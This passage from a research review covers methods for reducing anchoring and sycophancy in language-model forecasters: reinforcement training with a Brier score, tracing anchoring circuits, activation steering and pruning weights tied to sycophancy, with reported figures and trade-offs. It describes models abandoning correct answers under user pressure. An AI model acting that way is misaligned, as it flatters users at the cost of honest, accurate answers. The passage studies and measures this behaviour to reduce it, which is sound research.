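To find out what had improved, Ye and colleagues gave the original and trained models identical sets of articles. The trained model's Brier score was better by about 0.06. Its choice of articles mattered less, improving the scores of various models that read them by 0.011 to 0.016. The trained model was also better by 0.035 with no articles, so part of the gain came from more sensible default probabilities. But it also benefited more from reading the articles than the original model did, which indirectly suggests that it had become better at updating.

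None of the main experiments added a misleading number or a questioner's opinion to the prompt, so they do not test anchoring or echoing. The articles probably included some wrong predictions, and training may have taught the model to discount them, but it might not discount a remark from the person asking in the same way.

One version of the model kept a notebook of its beliefs from one forecast date to the next. It scored 0.630 on Forecast-Dojo, no better than the 0.626 of the version that started afresh each time. Ye and colleagues suggest that training did not directly reward the model for writing notes that helped later forecasts. The earlier estimates in the notebook may also have anchored later ones, although the experiment cannot show this.

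A detail of the training algorithm can undermine a proper scoring rule. The algorithm, GRPO, generates several forecasts for the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In its standard form, it also divides the differences by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Ye and colleagues show that the division changes the probabilities that earn the best reward. For a large group, the new target for outcome k is proportional to

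qₖ / (σₖ + ε),

where qₖ is the probability that the evidence supports, σₖ is the standard deviation of the scores the group would receive if k happened, and ε is a small constant.

For a yes-or-no question, when the forecasts in the group are similar, the odds of the new target are roughly the correct odds multiplied by the odds of the model's current forecast. A correct forecast of 40% is therefore pulled toward 31%, and a correct forecast of 80% toward 94%. If the questioner's remark had raised the forecast from 40% to 55%, the same exaggeration would widen the 15-point gap to about 29 points. Ye and colleagues found that removing the division improved the Brier score but hardly changed how often the most likely answer was right, so a developer who tracked only the share of correct answers would miss the problem.

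### Finding the pathways that carry an anchor

A developer can try to find and change the parts of a model that produce the shift, instead of training it on better answers. Owusu and colleagues looked for these parts in the Qwen and Llama models from their slot-machine experiment. They ranked internal connections by how much each seemed to contribute to the difference between the answers with and without the number.

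Each set of connections was tested by running the control prompt with all activity outside the set replaced by activity from the anchored prompt. If the set carries the anchor's influence, the answer should stay close to the unanchored one. Averaged over sets of different sizes, the best method recovered 92% to 97% of the difference. Methods that ranked whole components instead of connections recovered only 36% to 71%. Anchoring in these models therefore seems to depend more on how components are connected than on a few faulty components.

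Low and high anchors shared about two-thirds of their most important connections, and a set found with one worked nearly as well for the other. A single edit might therefore reduce both effects, but it might stop working after further training. In the base Qwen model, the top 5% of connections recovered 92% of the low anchor's effect, but a set of the same size chosen from the instruction-tuned version recovered only 29%.

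Owusu and colleagues did not try to reduce anchoring, so their study does not show how editing a model would affect the anchoring shift, warranted updating or accuracy. The same connections may also carry numbers that should affect the answer, such as a base rate of 30%. Anyone who weakens these connections would need to check that the model still responds to such numbers.

### Steering internal activity

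*CogBias* did try to reduce biases, using activation steering. The researchers added guidance to each question that either encouraged or discouraged a mental shortcut. They averaged the difference in the model's internal activity between the two versions to get a direction v, then subtracted a multiple of it while the model answered:

h′ = h − αv,

where h is the activity at one layer and α sets the strength of the change.

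Steering reduced the share of biased answers by an average of 27.9% in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, both now old models, on a group of judgement biases that included anchoring and base-rate neglect. Across 25 tests of general ability, Llama's average score fell by less than one percentage point, but Qwen's fell by 19 points, which is far too large a loss for a modest reduction in bias.

The reduction in bias is also doubtful evidence for the learned directions, because random directions reduced bias too and the learned ones did only 1.6% better. Much of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the model rather than removing a specific bias. For each model and type of bias, the researchers also searched 93 combinations of layer and strength using 100 questions, and picking the best of so many settings tends to exaggerate the benefit.

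The guidance meant to encourage judgement biases creates another problem for forecasting. It included the claim that "prior examples of similar situations often provide reliable indicators of future performance", which is also the reasoning behind using a base rate. Subtracting the resulting direction could make the model less likely to use the record of 40 similar data centres. *CogBias* measured biased answers and general ability, but not whether the model updated when warranted or how accurate its forecasts were.

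### Removing weights linked to sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues removed weights from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to find out whether sycophancy and useful updating depend on the same parts of a model. They collected 512 examples per model in which it abandoned a correct answer because the user suggested a wrong one or expressed doubt. For each weight w, they estimated how much its removal would discourage those responses:

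pruning score = average of −w × ∂ℓ/∂w,

where ℓ is a measure of how unlikely the model finds the response. They made a similar estimate for ordinary questions and instructions, and protected the weights that mattered most there. They then set the 1,000 remaining weights with the highest pruning scores to zero, out of several billion.

The table compares the Llama result with two other remedies. The instruction is a system prompt that tells the model to reflect before agreeing with the user.

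| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Answers changed under user pressure | Academic questions correct | Trivia questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.4% | 57.0% | 62.4% |
| 1,000 weights removed | 37.5% | 57.7% | 61.6% |
| Instruction against sycophancy | 21.8% | 35.9% | 37.2% |
| Activation steering | 55.0% | 45.0% | 21.6% |

The instruction reduced sycophancy most, but it also greatly reduced general knowledge, which removing weights barely affected. In Qwen, however, removing weights cut the rate of changed answers from 51.3% to 29.4%, while the instruction cut it only to 48.3%. Qwen's scores on tests of academic knowledge and programming fell by up to about four points after the weights were removed. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect on sycophancy in either model. The benefit of removing the selected weights extended to new questions and new kinds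 of pressure. For example, when a user argued for a wrong answer, Llama changed its answer in 55% of cases instead of 90%.

The cost appeared in warranted updating. The next table shows how far claims moved the log odds of the answer they supported.

| Claim | Llama, before and after | Qwen, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, from the user | 5.59 → 3.63 (−35%) | 16.37 → 9.42 (−42%) |
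| Correct answer, from a reliable source | 6.14 → 2.86 (−53%) | 24.86 → 18.72 (−25%) |

In Llama, the edit weakened the model's response to useful corrections more than its response to the user's wrong suggestions. Qwen had a better trade-off, but still lost a quarter of its response to reliable corrections. The models could still learn the meaning of made-up labels from examples about as well as before, so they had not simply become worse at using their prompts.

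Shapira and colleagues measured both the shift and whether models updated when they should. The other studies of training and editing did this only in part or not at all. Shapira and colleagues' accuracy tests covered general knowledge, reasoning and programming but not forecasts, so an edited model could pass all of them and still give poor probabilities for the data centre.

They then repeated the selection using examples of models following reliable sources instead of users. About a third of the 1,000 selected weights were the same as before, whereas repeating the original selection with different examples of sycophancy reproduced 70% to 85% of the original weights. The overlap helps explain why the edit also made models less responsive to useful corrections, but most of the weights differed, so a more selective edit may be possible. The researchers left corrections from reliable sources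 out of the examples used to protect other abilities, because they wanted to see how the edit would affect responses to them. A developer could add such corrections to those examples and test whether the model then resists a user's "I'd say 80%" while still responding to an inspection report.
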